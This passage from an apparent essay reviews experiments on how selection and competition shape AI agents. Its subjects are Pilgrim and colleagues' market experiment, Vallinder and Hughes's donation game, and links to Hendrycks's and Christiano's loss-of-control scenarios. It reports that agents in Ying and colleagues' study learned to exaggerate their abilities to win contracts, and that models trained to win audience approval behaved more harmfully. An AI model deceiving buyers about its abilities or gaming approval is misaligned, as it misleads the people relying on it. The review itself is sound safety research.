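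The experiment shows that selection can spread a harmful trait among AI agents even when nobody intends it and the agents have no motive. That supports Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness. It provides little evidence about whether people would lose control, since the experimenters wrote the market's rules and could have changed them. The bad result also depended on a buyer who paid for answers without checking them, much like the organisations in Part I of Christiano's story that pursue whatever they can measure. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest where checking is impossible or people don't bother to do it.

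Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game over ten generations, with the higher-scoring half surviving each time. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o, which suggests that results from a single model may not generalise. In a study by Ying and colleagues (2026), agents bid for contracts and revised their own instructions. They learned to exaggerate their abilities and won more work by doing so. This is closer to what Hendrycks feared, but each agent changed itself rather than evolving within a population of rivals.

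Pilgrim and colleagues cite Lewontin, Alchian and Hendrycks, and both sides of the dispute between Boudry and Müller. They don't cite Hanson, Bostrom, Christiano or Critch. The title of another experiment they cite, *Moloch's Bargain* by El and Zou (2025), comes from the older discussion, in which Scott Alexander popularized "Moloch" as a name for destructive competition. El and Zou found that training models to compete for an audience's approval also made them behave more harmfully.
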